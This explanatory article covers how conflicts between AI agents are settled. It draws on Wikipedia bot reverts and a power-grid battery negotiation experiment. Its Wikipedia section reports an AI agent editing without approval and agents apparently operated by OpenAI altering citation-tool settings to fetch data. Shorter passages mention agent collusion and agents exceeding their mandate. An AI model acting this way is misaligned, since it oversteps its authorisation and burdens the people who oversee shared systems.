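# How conflicts between AI agents are settled: negotiation, arbitration, judge agents and consensus

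## What a conflict between AI agents is and the ways to settle one

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal someone gave it and takes actions that affect others. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read instructions and write replies, plans and commands. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its mandate is what the principal has authorised it to do, including any limits. Two agents are in conflict when their demands or actions are incompatible, or when they act on contradictory accounts of what their principals agreed.

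Suppose a publisher's purchasing agent orders the German translation of a technical manual for €1,000, and the translation company's agent, which comes from a different maker, accepts the order. The money goes into escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until the buyer confirms delivery or someone decides a dispute. The seller's agent sends the file and asks for payment. The buyer's agent refuses to confirm delivery because it reads the order as requiring the publisher's own glossary, and the translation uses other terms. The seller's agent replies that the glossary was an optional attachment. Both agents are doing their job, but they disagree about what was ordered, so the €1,000 stays in escrow.

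### Who decides, and whom the decision binds

There are several ways out, and they differ in who decides and in whom the decision binds.

| Way of settling | Who decides | Whom it binds | In the translation dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties, and nobody else | Both, once they agree | The agents exchange offers until they agree on a price for corrections or give up |
| Mediation | The parties, on proposals from a third party | Both, if they accept | A mediator suggests a €100 discount, which either agent may refuse |
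| Arbitration | A third party, or a rule of precedence | Both, whether or not they like the result | An arbitrator releases the escrow or returns it |
| Judge agent | An AI model that hears the parties and gives a verdict | Nobody, unless someone gave the verdict binding force | A model compares order and file and finds for the buyer |
| Panel | Several judges, human or AI, by vote | As with a single judge | Five models read the file and three side with the buyer |
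| Consensus protocol | A group, by a fixed procedure and without a superior | Every member that follows the procedure | Twelve agents that keep a shared delivery record must enter one common answer |

The distinction between mediation and arbitration comes from human practice. The *Notes on Mediation* of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021) explain that a mediator helps the parties communicate but has no authority to impose a solution. A signed mediated settlement can still be binding, and the Singapore Convention on Mediation, a 2018 treaty, provides for its enforcement across borders. In mediation the parties consent to an outcome they have seen, whereas in arbitration they consent to a procedure, often long before a dispute arises. The *Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration* (UNCITRAL, 2008) bases the arbitrator's power on an agreement that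 may cover disputes "which have arisen or which may arise".

Engineers use the word "arbitration" more loosely. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026), a paper on agents in simulated spaces, it means whatever rule the environment applies when two requests clash, and the agents never agreed to that rule. The decision is binding in both uses, but a party that never consented has a stronger claim to ask whether the rule is fair.

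A judge agent may have no power to impose its verdict. If the buyer's and seller's agents read the verdict and go on bargaining, the judge works as a mediator or an adviser. If the same model is connected to the escrow account, it is an arbitrator, so a change of settings is enough to combine the two roles in one agent. Among people, the roles tend to stay separate. UNCITRAL notes that many jurisdictions bar a mediator from later arbitrating the same dispute unless the parties agree otherwise.

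In consensus protocols, a Byzantine agent is a group member that may behave arbitrarily, including dishonestly. Validity means that any value the group agrees on is allowed, and liveness means that the group reaches a decision.

### Five kinds of conflict

The most detailed recent classification comes from telecommunications, where agents tune radio cells, choose routes and allocate capacity on shared networks. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, distinguish five kinds of conflict. Their text is an Internet-Draft of June 2026, a working document that expires after six months and that no standards group has adopted. In their account, conflicts arise from actions, so an agent that only observes and reports can get into a conflict only through the agents that act on its reports.

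In a hard contradiction, no plan or allocation of resources can satisfy both demands. For example, one instruction limits a radio cell's data rate to below 5 megabits per second (Mbps), and another requires more than 8 Mbps on the same cell. Someone has to withdraw a demand, or a priority rule has to determine which one applies.

Soft contradictions are the most common kind in operation, according to Janz and colleagues. For example, one agent has a minimum for bandwidth and another has a maximum for cost. More bandwidth usually costs more, but agents generally can't know in advance whether a particular pair of limits can both be met. The agents can settle somewhere between their demands, so negotiation makes sense. Competition for a limited resource, such as computing time, is also a soft contradiction.

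In an ordering conflict, the result depends on who goes first. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* describes a simple case in which two agents request the same cell of a simulated space, or the same object with limited capacity. Each request is valid alone, but granting both may be impossible. If the environment grants requests in the order that replies arrive, an agent may get access simply because its model answers faster. Refusing all conflicting requests removes this effect, but the agents may then get nothing useful done.

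Actions on different things can have interfering effects. For example, one function tilts an antenna to improve coverage while another saves power and undoes the gain. Janz and colleagues rate this the most difficult class of conflict because it occurs in the running system and does not appear in any specification.

In the last kind of conflict, a standing rule blocks an agent's action. The rule is a constraint that nobody expressed as a goal, such as a built-in policy or a setting an engineer entered by hand, so the agent has no counterpart to bargain with. Suppose the publisher's agent and the translation company's agent settle on €900, but the publisher's payment software rejects partial payments. The two agents have resolved their own conflict, but the payment still can't go through.

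The draft treats another division, which cuts across all five types, as more important for choosing a remedy. Some conflicts are visible on inspection of the plans, while others appear only when the system tries to carry all of them out at once. *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*, a set of slides by Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) for a research meeting in Vienna, puts hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and collisions with standing rules mostly in the first group, and soft contradictions and interfering effects mostly in the second. A checker that reads the plans beforehand can catch the conflict between the 5 Mbps limit and the 8 Mbps minimum, but it will miss the antenna conflict. The slides add that hidden conflicts dominate live operation. This is plausible for a busy network, but the slides give no counts, and the proportion could be quite different among purchasing agents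 or personal assistants.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a game-theoretic definition of conflict. When the parties' interests partly coincide and partly diverge, it defines a conflict as any outcome that is not Pareto efficient. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make one party better off without making another worse off.

In the translation example, suppose that correcting the terms would cost the seller €100 and is worth €300 to the buyer. If the buyer pays a supplement *p* for the correction, the buyer gains 300 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 100, so their combined gain is €200 whatever *p* is. Any supplement between €100 and €300 leaves both at least as well off as before, and all of these deals are efficient. Leaving the text uncorrected wastes the €200, and Hammond and colleagues would call that outcome conflict. On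 their definition, agents with opposed demands avoid conflict altogether if they strike an efficient bargain. The definition is useful for finding waste, but it does not distinguish a supplement of €110 from one of €290.

This sort of waste is easy to produce. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even with the most advanced models, the shared resource survived only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, so the figure illustrates the problem but does not measure today's agents.

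### Conflicts of interest and disagreements about facts

The translation dispute contains three questions that have to be settled in different ways. Whether the file follows the glossary is a question of fact, which anyone with both documents can check. Whether the order made the glossary compulsory is a question of interpretation. Who should pay the €100 for corrections is a conflict of interest, which would remain even if the agents agreed on everything else. Evidence can settle the question of fact, but the conflict of interest takes a trade or a rule to settle.

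For Janz and colleagues, a disagreement between two agents about the state of the network matters only so far as it pushes them towards incompatible actions, and a separate layer of software is meant to keep their views consistent. That is reasonable where some system holds the authoritative record, but two companies often share no such record, and each may profit if its own version is accepted. The seller's agent, for example, claims that the glossary was optional, and €1,000 depends on that claim. Such a dispute about facts is also a conflict of interest, and whoever settles it has to allow for selective evidence.

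More information does not always help, either. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, point out that agents built on language models can start from identical information and reach contradictory conclusions. They also describe an alert to "slow down due to road conditions", which driving agents may interpret differently. Their division differs from the one made here: they group goals with knowledge, and interpretations with ethical values. Asking whether evidence could end a dispute seems more useful for choosing how to settle it.

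### Why it matters that different people built the agents

If one company ran both agents in the translation dispute, an employee could read both sets of instructions, see what each agent wanted and overrule one of them. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* that classical schemes often assume a similar arrangement, in which a single coordinator knows the state of the whole system and every agent's objectives. The assumption fails once people design the agents independently and have reasons to keep their goals private. The publisher's agent would weaken its position by revealing that the correction is worth €300, so a mediator has to work without that number or find a way to elicit it.

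The agents also have no common superior. The publisher's manager cannot give orders to the translation company's agent, and an arbitrator's authority must come from a contract, a law or the operator of the platform where the agents meet. Authority can be unclear even within one side. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an agent usually serves more than one principal: its developer, the organisation that deploys it, the operator and the end user may all have claims on its behaviour, and those claims may conflict.

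Agents that run on different models and separate code face further difficulties. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another, an advantage that agents from rival makers lack. The agents may not even share an ontology, the set of terms and relations in which a system describes its world. *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem for networks. An agent that cannot inspect another's code must also rely on the other's promise to keep a bargain. Hammond and colleagues list the inability to make credible commitments among the major recognised causes of costly conflict. Software could in principle make more credible commitments than people can, because a program can disclose how it will act, but they describe most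 results in that area as theoretical. They also doubt any remedy that requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm or change its objectives, since private, self-interested developers are not obliged to comply.

Better-behaved individual agents will therefore not remove the problem, since the translation dispute can arise between two faithful agents. People's goals differ and often clash, so fitting an agent to one person is arguably not enough. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes this point by comparison with the law, which already has to deal with a trustee who must treat several beneficiaries impartially.

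### Earlier research

Computer scientists worked on bargaining programs long before language models existed. In 1980 Reid G. Smith introduced the Contract Net Protocol, in which a manager agent announces a task, contractor agents bid or decline, and the manager awards the task to the contractor with the most suitable bid. This works well among agents with a common goal. Selfish contractors can exploit it by bidding for everything and carrying out only the most profitable work, because they can drop a job just by sending a cancellation. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed a penalty for withdrawal that the parties fix in advance. Agent communication languages, above all that of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), gave programs from different makers a common set of message types for making, accepting and refusing proposals.

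Formal argumentation, as in Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory, treats a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. A group of arguments is admissible if none of its members attacks another and the group attacks every argument that attacks one of them. Suppose *a* is "withhold payment, the glossary was ignored", *b* is "the glossary was optional", which attacks *a*, and *c* is "the signed order makes the glossary compulsory", which attacks *b*. Then *a* and *c* together are admissible, but *b* alone is not, because nothing attacks *c*. The theory determines which arguments stand once someone has written down the attacks, but it doesn't help decide whether the signed order really makes the glossary compulsory. Agents built on language models can at least argue that point in ordinary language, though ordinary language is ambiguous.

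### How to test a settlement

The fact that a dispute has ended is weak evidence that it ended well. The two standards that matter are alignment and fairness, and each consists of three questions.

Alignment here means that an agent stays within its principal's mandate and meets its obligations to third parties. The first question is therefore whether each agent had the authority to accept the terms it agreed to. In human mediation, UNCITRAL advises a party whose authority to settle is limited, for instance because a board must approve the deal, to tell the mediator and the other side at the outset. An agent with permission to spend €1,000 that concedes a €200 supplement has exceeded its mandate, even if the bargain is sensible. Cases are harder when the mandate is a few lines of text that never mention supplements.

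Two agents can quickly reach a settlement that suits them both but harms people outside the dispute. Hammond and colleagues use the term "collusion" for unwelcome cooperation, such as between sellers who ought to be competing. They also imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which helps the user but harms other diners.

Alignment also depends on whether a human can review the result and reverse it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls an agent corrigible if it is open to correction or shutdown by authorised humans. It distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. In a dispute, a submissive agent may give way to its opponent as readily as to its owner. Humans need a record to review the result and enough time to reverse it. The UNCITRAL model law lets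 a party ask a court to set an award aside, and Janz and colleagues want human review wherever the consequences for a network are significant. A court can order the return of €1,000, but it cannot recall 5,000 manuals printed with the wrong terms.

Fairness of outcome concerns how evenly the parties share gains and concessions. In the translation example, a supplement of €200 gives each side a gain of €100, while one of €290 gives the buyer €10 and the seller €190. These figures assume that the seller owes no correction. If the order made the glossary compulsory, the buyer was entitled to a free correction, and even a supplement of €200 leaves the buyer €200 worse off than it should be. Nobody can judge whether the shares are fair without first settling what the parties agreed.

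Procedural fairness means that both sides are heard under the same rules, whoever built their agents. The UNCITRAL model law requires equal treatment of the parties and a full opportunity for each to present its case. Under the guidance for human mediators, they should have no interest in the outcome and should disclose anything that could raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality. If the company that made the seller's agent also made the judge agent, it seems that this connection should at least be disclosed.

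A sharper check is to run the dispute again with the agents swapped, so that the seller's agent speaks for the buyer and the buyer's agent for the seller, while the order, the file and the glossary stay the same. If the verdict changes, it depended on something other than the case, such as one agent's skill, the judge's preference for a certain style, or the order of speaking. Such effects are to be expected, since Hu and colleagues note that a joint plan may come out differently if agent A proposes before agent B, even from identical starting conditions. But language models vary from one run to the next, so a single swap proves little, and a live dispute over €1,000 will hardly justify the many repetitions a fair trial takes. A changed result is also a more serious problem in arbitration than in negotiation. People accept, within bounds, that a better negotiator gets a better price, and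 some will accept the same of a better agent, but an arbitrator's finding on whether the glossary was compulsory should not depend on which agent represents which side.

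## Wikipedia's editing bots: what counts as a conflict

Wikipedia has one of the longest public records of separately written software agents acting on the same material. Its first editing bot started work in 2002, and volunteers have since registered thousands to fix links, undo vandalism, check spelling and put notices on pages. The older ones follow fixed rules and contain no language model. Wikipedia stores the successive versions of each page, so anyone can check which account changed what. Two research teams did this for overlapping years and drew nearly opposite conclusions about how often the bots were in conflict.

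### Counting reverts

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years, 2001 to 2010. It measured disagreement through reverts, which are edits that undo another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. To find reverts, the researchers computed a hash, a short code derived from the full text, for every version of every article. Two versions with the same hash have the same text, so the later one restores the earlier one. The method records a revert by the editor who restored the text against the editor who made the first change after the earlier version. It needs no knowledge of the language or the subject, so it can cover whole editions.

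The team checked the user pages of 6,627 accounts that looked like bots and kept 1,549, each linked to a human owner. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times in the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. Across the language editions, the average for bots ranged from 24 reverts in German to 185 in Portuguese.

These averages mostly reflect how much bots edit. English bots reverted other bots about 2 times per 1,000 edits, while people reverted other people about 79 times. The nearly eightfold gap between Portuguese and German bots also shrinks, to about 6 and 4 reverts per 1,000 edits respectively. Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore deny that bots fight more than people do.

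The team was more concerned about the pattern over time. Among pairs of bots on the English Wikipedia with at least one revert between them, 46% had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. The team concluded that bots built to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", and thought this was probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. In 2013 Wikidata, a central database, took over those links, and the team believed that this had ended the conflict they observed.

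### The same reverts in context

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the count and then looked at what the bots were doing. They found 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, 561,936 of them in articles.

By this measure, the most aggressive bot on record was Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia within 20 days in March 2013. It was removing old links between language editions, which Wikidata had made redundant. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission in February, and the volunteers who review bots approved the task within two days.

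Cooperation can produce the same trace, as a smaller case shows. A redirect is a page that only forwards readers to an article's current title. The article on relations between Japan and the United States has had three titles that differ only in punctuation. Title A has a hyphen, B has a longer dash, and C has a longer dash with spaces around it.

| Date | Event | Where page A then leads |
|---|---|---|
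| July 2008 | An editor renames the article from A to B | To B |
| 15 February 2009 | A second editor renames it from B to C | To B, which now forwards to C |
| Less than five hours later | Xqbot shortens the chain | To C |
| 15 September 2009 | A third editor renames it from C back to B | To C, which now forwards to B |
| The same day | DarknessBot shortens the chain | To B |

DarknessBot's edit restored the exact text page A had before Xqbot's edit, so the hashes match and the method records a revert. But both bots were running the same published code for the same purpose, and swapping them would have changed nothing. Any disagreement was among the human editors, who may only have been following a style guide that changed in the meantime. The renaming in September caused 24 more reverts of this kind within a few minutes.

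Updating redirects and language links accounts for 95.8% of the bot-on-bot reverts in articles. Half of the reverts in articles undid an edit that was at least 62 days old, and 93.9% were not followed by a revert from the other bot on the same page. This is compatible with the 46% of English pairs that had reverts in both directions, because that figure covers everything a pair did across the encyclopedia. Two bots that clean up thousands of redirects will eventually each undo some of the other's work, even if they never revert back and forth on the same page.

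To estimate how much real conflict remained, Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by the summaries that bots attach to their edits. They used more than 60 text patterns and checked random samples of the edits by hand. Their cautious estimate is that at most 4% of the reverts in articles were conflicts, which includes every revert they could not classify. Their narrower estimate of about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts, counts only known or possible conflicts in which the two bots reverted each other on the same page, with less than 180 days between edit and revert.

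Both estimates assume that the summaries are true, but a faulty bot can attach a false one. Geiger and Halfaker are also long-standing Wikipedia contributors who know the English edition best, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site. The 0.5% figure could therefore be far off. The broader finding is better supported, because Tsvetkova's team had also traced most of the reverts to bots that maintain language links. The two teams disagree mainly about whether one bot undoing another's work is in itself a conflict.

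### How the real conflicts ended

Mathbot kept lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics up to date and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the article's title. FrescoBot shortened such links every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update lengthened them again. The bots went back and forth 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. Their developers did not disagree about the links, and a change to the code ended the conflict after someone raised it on a discussion page.

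In July 2016 a different pair of bots made 41 reverts on one page in four days. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and Cyberbot II deleted the text again. They reverted each other 396 times in all. Several editors alerted Cyberbot II's developer, who switched the bot off, fixed the bug, restarted the bot and posted an explanation.

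Another dispute over Mathbot was a disagreement between people. Its lists linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a title. The mathematics editors found these links useful, but Wikipedia's guidelines discourage them, and other bots kept removing them. The argument moved from the developer's discussion page to a wider debate and a straw poll, with dozens of participants. After two months and 17,500 words, they agreed on a compromise that gave both sides most of what they wanted. The lists in the encyclopedia would follow the guidelines, and Mathbot would keep separate lists in the mathematics editors' own workspace.

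These settlements rely on a procedure that dates from 2004 on English Wikipedia. Before a bot may edit articles, its operator must get permission for a specific, well-defined task from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of developers and other volunteers. The operator must answer objections both before and after approval, and the group can withdraw approval if the operator doesn't. Any administrator, a volunteer with extra technical powers, can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task. The hardest cases can go to the Arbitration Committee, which works somewhat like a supreme court for the site. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, approvals also lapse when both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

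This arrangement does well on alignment. The approved task states publicly what the bot may do, the operator is a known person, and humans can stop the bot and restore the pages. The procedure also seems fair, since every operator faces the same rules and can argue in the open, though newcomers may find the discussions hostile. In every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, editors had already found and resolved the problem, although the one over link syntax took more than two years. The main drawback is the time it takes from volunteers. One discussion about the format of a list ran to 17,500 words, which few businesses would accept.

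### Why contradiction is a poor trigger

If an automatic arbitrator intervened in every article where one bot undid another's edit, at least 96 of every 100 interventions would interrupt routine work, even on the cautious estimate. If it always kept the earlier edit, it would have stopped Addbot, leaving thousands of redundant links in place, and Page A would still have led to an outdated title.

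The arbitrator could use a stricter trigger, waiting until two bots had reverted each other on the same page with less than 180 days between edit and revert. Geiger and Halfaker's counts include 30,642 reverts of this kind, but only the 3,007 in their narrower estimate are known or possible conflicts, so about nine in ten alarms would still be false. For example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires, often after 7 or 30 days. If administrators lock the page repeatedly, the two bots appear to be in a long edit war.

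Speed is a better clue, because known fights mostly involve reverts within minutes to days. Knowing whether the instructions changed between the two edits is even more useful. Xqbot and DarknessBot each acted after a person had renamed the article, whereas Mathbot and FrescoBot repeated the same two edits while their instructions stayed the same. Sometimes a new instruction reaches only one of the bots. In 2009 editors chose a longer name for a category of video games, and an administrator told Cydebot to move the pages but left the old redirect in place. RussBot followed the redirect and moved them all back. RussBot's developer noticed, removed the redirect and told Cydebot's developer what had happened.

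To tell these cases apart, a resolver needs to know each agent's task and the decision it is carrying out, as well as its actions. Wikipedia's approval requests record the tasks, and on English Wikipedia a bot's edit summary often names the discussion behind a change. These records would also help identify disputes that a count of reverts misses because they never lead to one. For example, people argue at length about what bots should be allowed to do, and an operator who loses that argument before approval never runs the bot.

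### AI agents without approval

An agent built on a language model began editing Wikipedia under the account TomWikiAssist in the first week of March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the company Covexent, ran the agent, which researched and wrote new articles by itself. It disclosed that it was an AI when a volunteer asked. ForkLog reports that the editor Ilyas Lebleu then blocked it under the existing rule against unregistered bots.

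Posts on the agent's blog said the block was fair because nobody had applied for approval, but objected to questions about whether its owner had told it to edit. According to the posts, quoted by Gizmodo, the agent had a general instruction to edit Wikipedia, and it chose the articles and made changes without human approval. On that account, the agent did what its principal asked but broke the site's rules. Who gave the instruction also matters under those rules, because editors need to know who will answer for the edits.

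On 20 March English Wikipedia's editors voted 40 to 2 to ban the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, according to Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent γιατί το απέκλεισαν* (2026). Editors may still use them to correct their own text and to translate from languages they know well enough to check the translation. Lebleu, who had proposed the rule, said that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", as quoted in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Ordinary bots also work around the clock, but each has a narrow task that a committee can examine in advance, unlike an agent that chooses what to write about. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales suggests that agents could alert editors to news but should not edit directly.

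TomWikiAssist was easy to deal with because it disclosed that it was an AI agent. If administrators can block only the agents they recognise, the rule most affects operators who are open about their agents and gives other operators a reason to hide theirs.

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), nearly all were trial edits in sandboxes (testing areas), but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it. Nobody had sought approval for any of the edits. The foundation complained of the effort of investigating the activity and tracing its source, and asked AI companies to make their agents easy for site owners to identify. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried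 to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with the foundation.

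## Two power-grid agents dispute the same batteries: negotiation, mediation and a formula compared

In an April 2026 experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, one agent tried to discharge a pair of batteries in the same hour that another tried to charge them. Unlike most of the Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits, these two agents had opposed aims. Poudel and colleagues tested direct negotiation, a mediator agent and a fixed formula on this conflict, so the three can be compared on a single case.

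### The disputed hour

A utility that delivers electricity to homes and businesses may run programs from several vendors on one control platform. Each program sends setpoints, which are target values for devices such as generators and batteries. If two programs control the same device and nothing resolves the conflict, the device follows whichever setpoint came last, as Reiman and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *From Modular ADMS to Plug-and-Play Ops*. *App Deconfliction* (Reiman, Poudel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, proposed adding a processing stage that turns the competing requests into one value per device. The 2026 experiment gives each program an agent that bargains on its behalf and uses the program as a tool.

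The team simulated a standard test network with 123 connection points and added two diesel generators of 0.3 megawatts (MW) each, three solar plants and two batteries. One battery can charge or discharge at up to 0.15 MW, the other at up to 0.1875 MW. The demand, sunshine and price data were synthetic.

Let *D* be the total diesel output and *B* the total battery output, which is negative while the batteries charge. The reserve agent minimises *D* + *B*, because that saves fuel and fills the batteries for an outage. The cost agent minimises the cost of supply, counting grid electricity at the current rate, diesel at its running cost and battery energy at the day's average rate. Discharging the batteries therefore lowers this cost whenever the grid price is above average.

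In the 19th hour of the simulated day, the cost agent's ideal was full diesel output (*D* = 0.6) and full discharge (*B* = 0.3375). The reserve agent's ideal was no diesel (*D* = 0) and full charging (*B* = −0.3375). They had no dispute about solar power. The team partly staged the clash over the batteries by starting them half full for this test, because when the reserve agent had sole control all day, the batteries were full within a few hours and then sat idle.

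Both agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One tool gave each agent its ideal setpoints, and a second helped it make concessions. The agent chose a flexibility factor between 0 (least flexible) and 1 (most flexible), and the second tool moved the agent's last proposal towards the current compromise while harming the agent's own objective as little as possible. The agent could try up to five factors before making a proposal. Each reply contained private reasoning and a public message, so an agent could bargain without disclosing its objective. The limit was ten rounds, and the team ran 20 trials of each method. Every trial used the same hour, so the results varied only because the language model's answers varied.

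### How each method works

In direct negotiation, the agents send each other offers and counter-offers with reasons until both accept the same setpoints.

In mediation, each agent sends its proposal to a third agent, the mediator, which returns a compromise. The agents accept it or submit new proposals. The mediator gives more weight to the agent that has been more flexible, and both agents have this information.

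The third method replaces the mediator with a calculation. In the terms used earlier it is arbitration by a rule, because if the agents have not agreed after ten rounds, the last computed compromise takes effect anyway. Reiman, Sadnan and colleagues (2024) designed the original version for conventional programs in *Game Theoretic Orchestration for Cooperation among Power Distribution System Applications*, and Poudel's team changed the weights to suit language models. For two agents with bids *x*₁ and *x*₂ and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the compromise is the weighted centre

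*c* = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂).

Both weights are 1 in the opening round. After that, each agent's weight is

*w* = (distance from its opening bid to the last centre) / (distance from its current bid to the last centre).

Suppose the dispute is only about total diesel output. The agents open at 0.6 and 0, so the first centre is 0.3. They then bid 0.45 and 0.05. The first agent's distance from the centre falls from 0.3 to 0.15, which gives it a weight of 2. The second agent's distance falls from 0.3 to 0.25, which gives it a weight of 1.2. The new centre is (2 × 0.45 + 1.2 × 0.05) / 3.2 = 0.30. A plain average of the two bids would be 0.25, which would penalise the first agent for conceding more.

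The centre has not moved, and with two agents and one device it never will, as long as neither agent bids past it. Each bid's weight times its distance from the centre always equals the opening distance (2 × 0.15 and 1.2 × 0.25 are both 0.3), so the two bids balance. The weights therefore protect an agent that concedes, but they don't reward it. A more extreme opening bid does help. If the first agent opened at 0.8, the centre would be at 0.4 throughout. Neither agent could exaggerate like this in the experiment, because their ideals were already at the physical limits of the devices, but a dispute over a price has no such limits.

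With several devices, concessions can change the result, because an agent can give way on one device and hold firm on another. In one exchange from the mediated method, the cost agent opened with each diesel generator at 0.3 MW and the batteries at full discharge. The mediator proposed 0.15 MW per generator and idle batteries. The cost agent replied with 0.168 MW per generator and lowered its total battery demand from 0.3375 to 0.315 MW. It had closed 88% of the gap to the mediator's proposal on diesel but only 7% on the batteries. The formula would raise its weight from 1 to about 1.4, and the extra weight would also count towards its demand on the batteries. Reiman and Mukherjee want to encourage this behaviour, in which each program gives way where it loses little by doing so.

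They also list two drawbacks of the weighted formula. To bid well, an agent has to solve a hard optimisation problem that includes forecasting the other programs' behaviour, and the bids approach agreement only slowly. The rule for ending the game creates a further weakness. If one agent's bid equals the last centre, its weight becomes infinite and the bidding stops. Either agent can therefore impose the current compromise by accepting it, whereas in direct negotiation both have to accept.

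### Results

The team picked one trial of each method at random to show how the bidding went. The negotiating agents agreed in 5 rounds, on no diesel and a total battery discharge of 0.235 MW. Mediation took 9 rounds. The agents using the formula did not agree within 10 rounds. The cost agent kept asking to discharge the batteries and the reserve agent kept asking to charge them. The reserve agent also cut its flexibility factor from 0.3 in the early rounds to 0.02 in the last.

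The success scores are averages over the 20 trials. A score of 1 means the agent got its ideal outcome, and 0 means it got its worst. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Method | Trial shown | Cost agent | Reserve agent | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Agreement in 5 rounds | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 0.07 |
| Mediator | Agreement in 9 rounds | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.14 | 0.12 |
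| Formula | No agreement in 10 rounds | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.19 | 0.07 |
| Splitting the difference | No bargaining | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On average, all three methods gave both agents more than splitting the difference. This was possible because the reserve agent's objective counts a megawatt from a generator the same as a megawatt from a battery, while the cost agent's objective gives more weight to the batteries. Splitting the difference gives *D* = 0.3 and *B* = 0. Replacing the diesel with battery power, so that *D* = 0 and *B* = 0.3, leaves the reserve agent no worse off and helps the cost agent. Running the generators while the batteries still have unused discharge capacity is therefore wasteful. The negotiated run ended at *D* = 0 and *B* = 0.235, which gives part of the gain to the reserve agent.

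### Whether structure makes a settlement fairer

Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structured methods produce more consistent and fairer results, but less efficient ones. They compared each trial with the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. The negotiated outcomes lay on the front but varied widely, and many were far from equal sacrifice, where both agents fall equally short of their ideals. Outcomes from the mediator and the formula varied less and were closer to equal sacrifice, but they were off the front.

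The average scores show a different order. The gap between the two agents is as large under the formula as in negotiation, and it is largest with the mediator, which was supposed to be fairer than negotiation. Both agents also score 0.04 higher in negotiation than under the formula, so an agent choosing in advance from these averages alone would prefer negotiation to the formula whichever side it was on.

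Both findings can be true, because unfairness in opposite directions cancels out in an average. If one trial ends 0.8 to 0.4 and the next 0.4 to 0.8, both are lopsided, but the average is 0.6 to 0.6. Poudel's team judged fairness by how close the points on a scatter plot lie to the line of equal sacrifice but gave no average distance, so it is hard to say how much the structure improved fairness. The formula is the most rigid method but has a higher combined score than the mediator, so the efficiency claim does not hold as a simple trend either.

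Whether single trials or averages matter more depends on what is at stake. A utility that settles such a dispute every hour can accept a result that favors one agent if the next result favors the other. But if the power fails while the batteries are empty, better results in other hours don't make up for the outage.

The variation in negotiated results also seems avoidable in this case. Both objectives are linear and any blend of two feasible settings is feasible, so a platform could run the negotiation 20 times and apply the average of the agreed settings. That would give the agents 0.67 and 0.60 with hardly any variation. An outcome can also be both efficient and equal, because the Pareto front crosses the line of equal sacrifice as it runs from one agent's ideal to the other's. Even a mix of about 63% of the average negotiated setting and 37% of the average mediated one would give each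 agent about 0.61. The trade-off between efficiency and equality comes from these procedures and prompts, and Poudel's team expects that changing them could improve the results.

Equal sacrifice is also only one idea of fairness. It treats half of the possible saving as equivalent to half of the possible reserve, which may suit a mild evening but not the night before a storm. Janz and colleagues make a similar objection to weighted sums, because the choice of weights contains unstated operating decisions. The formula starts both agents at a weight of 1, which is also a decision about how much reserves matter.

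### Comparison with other experiments

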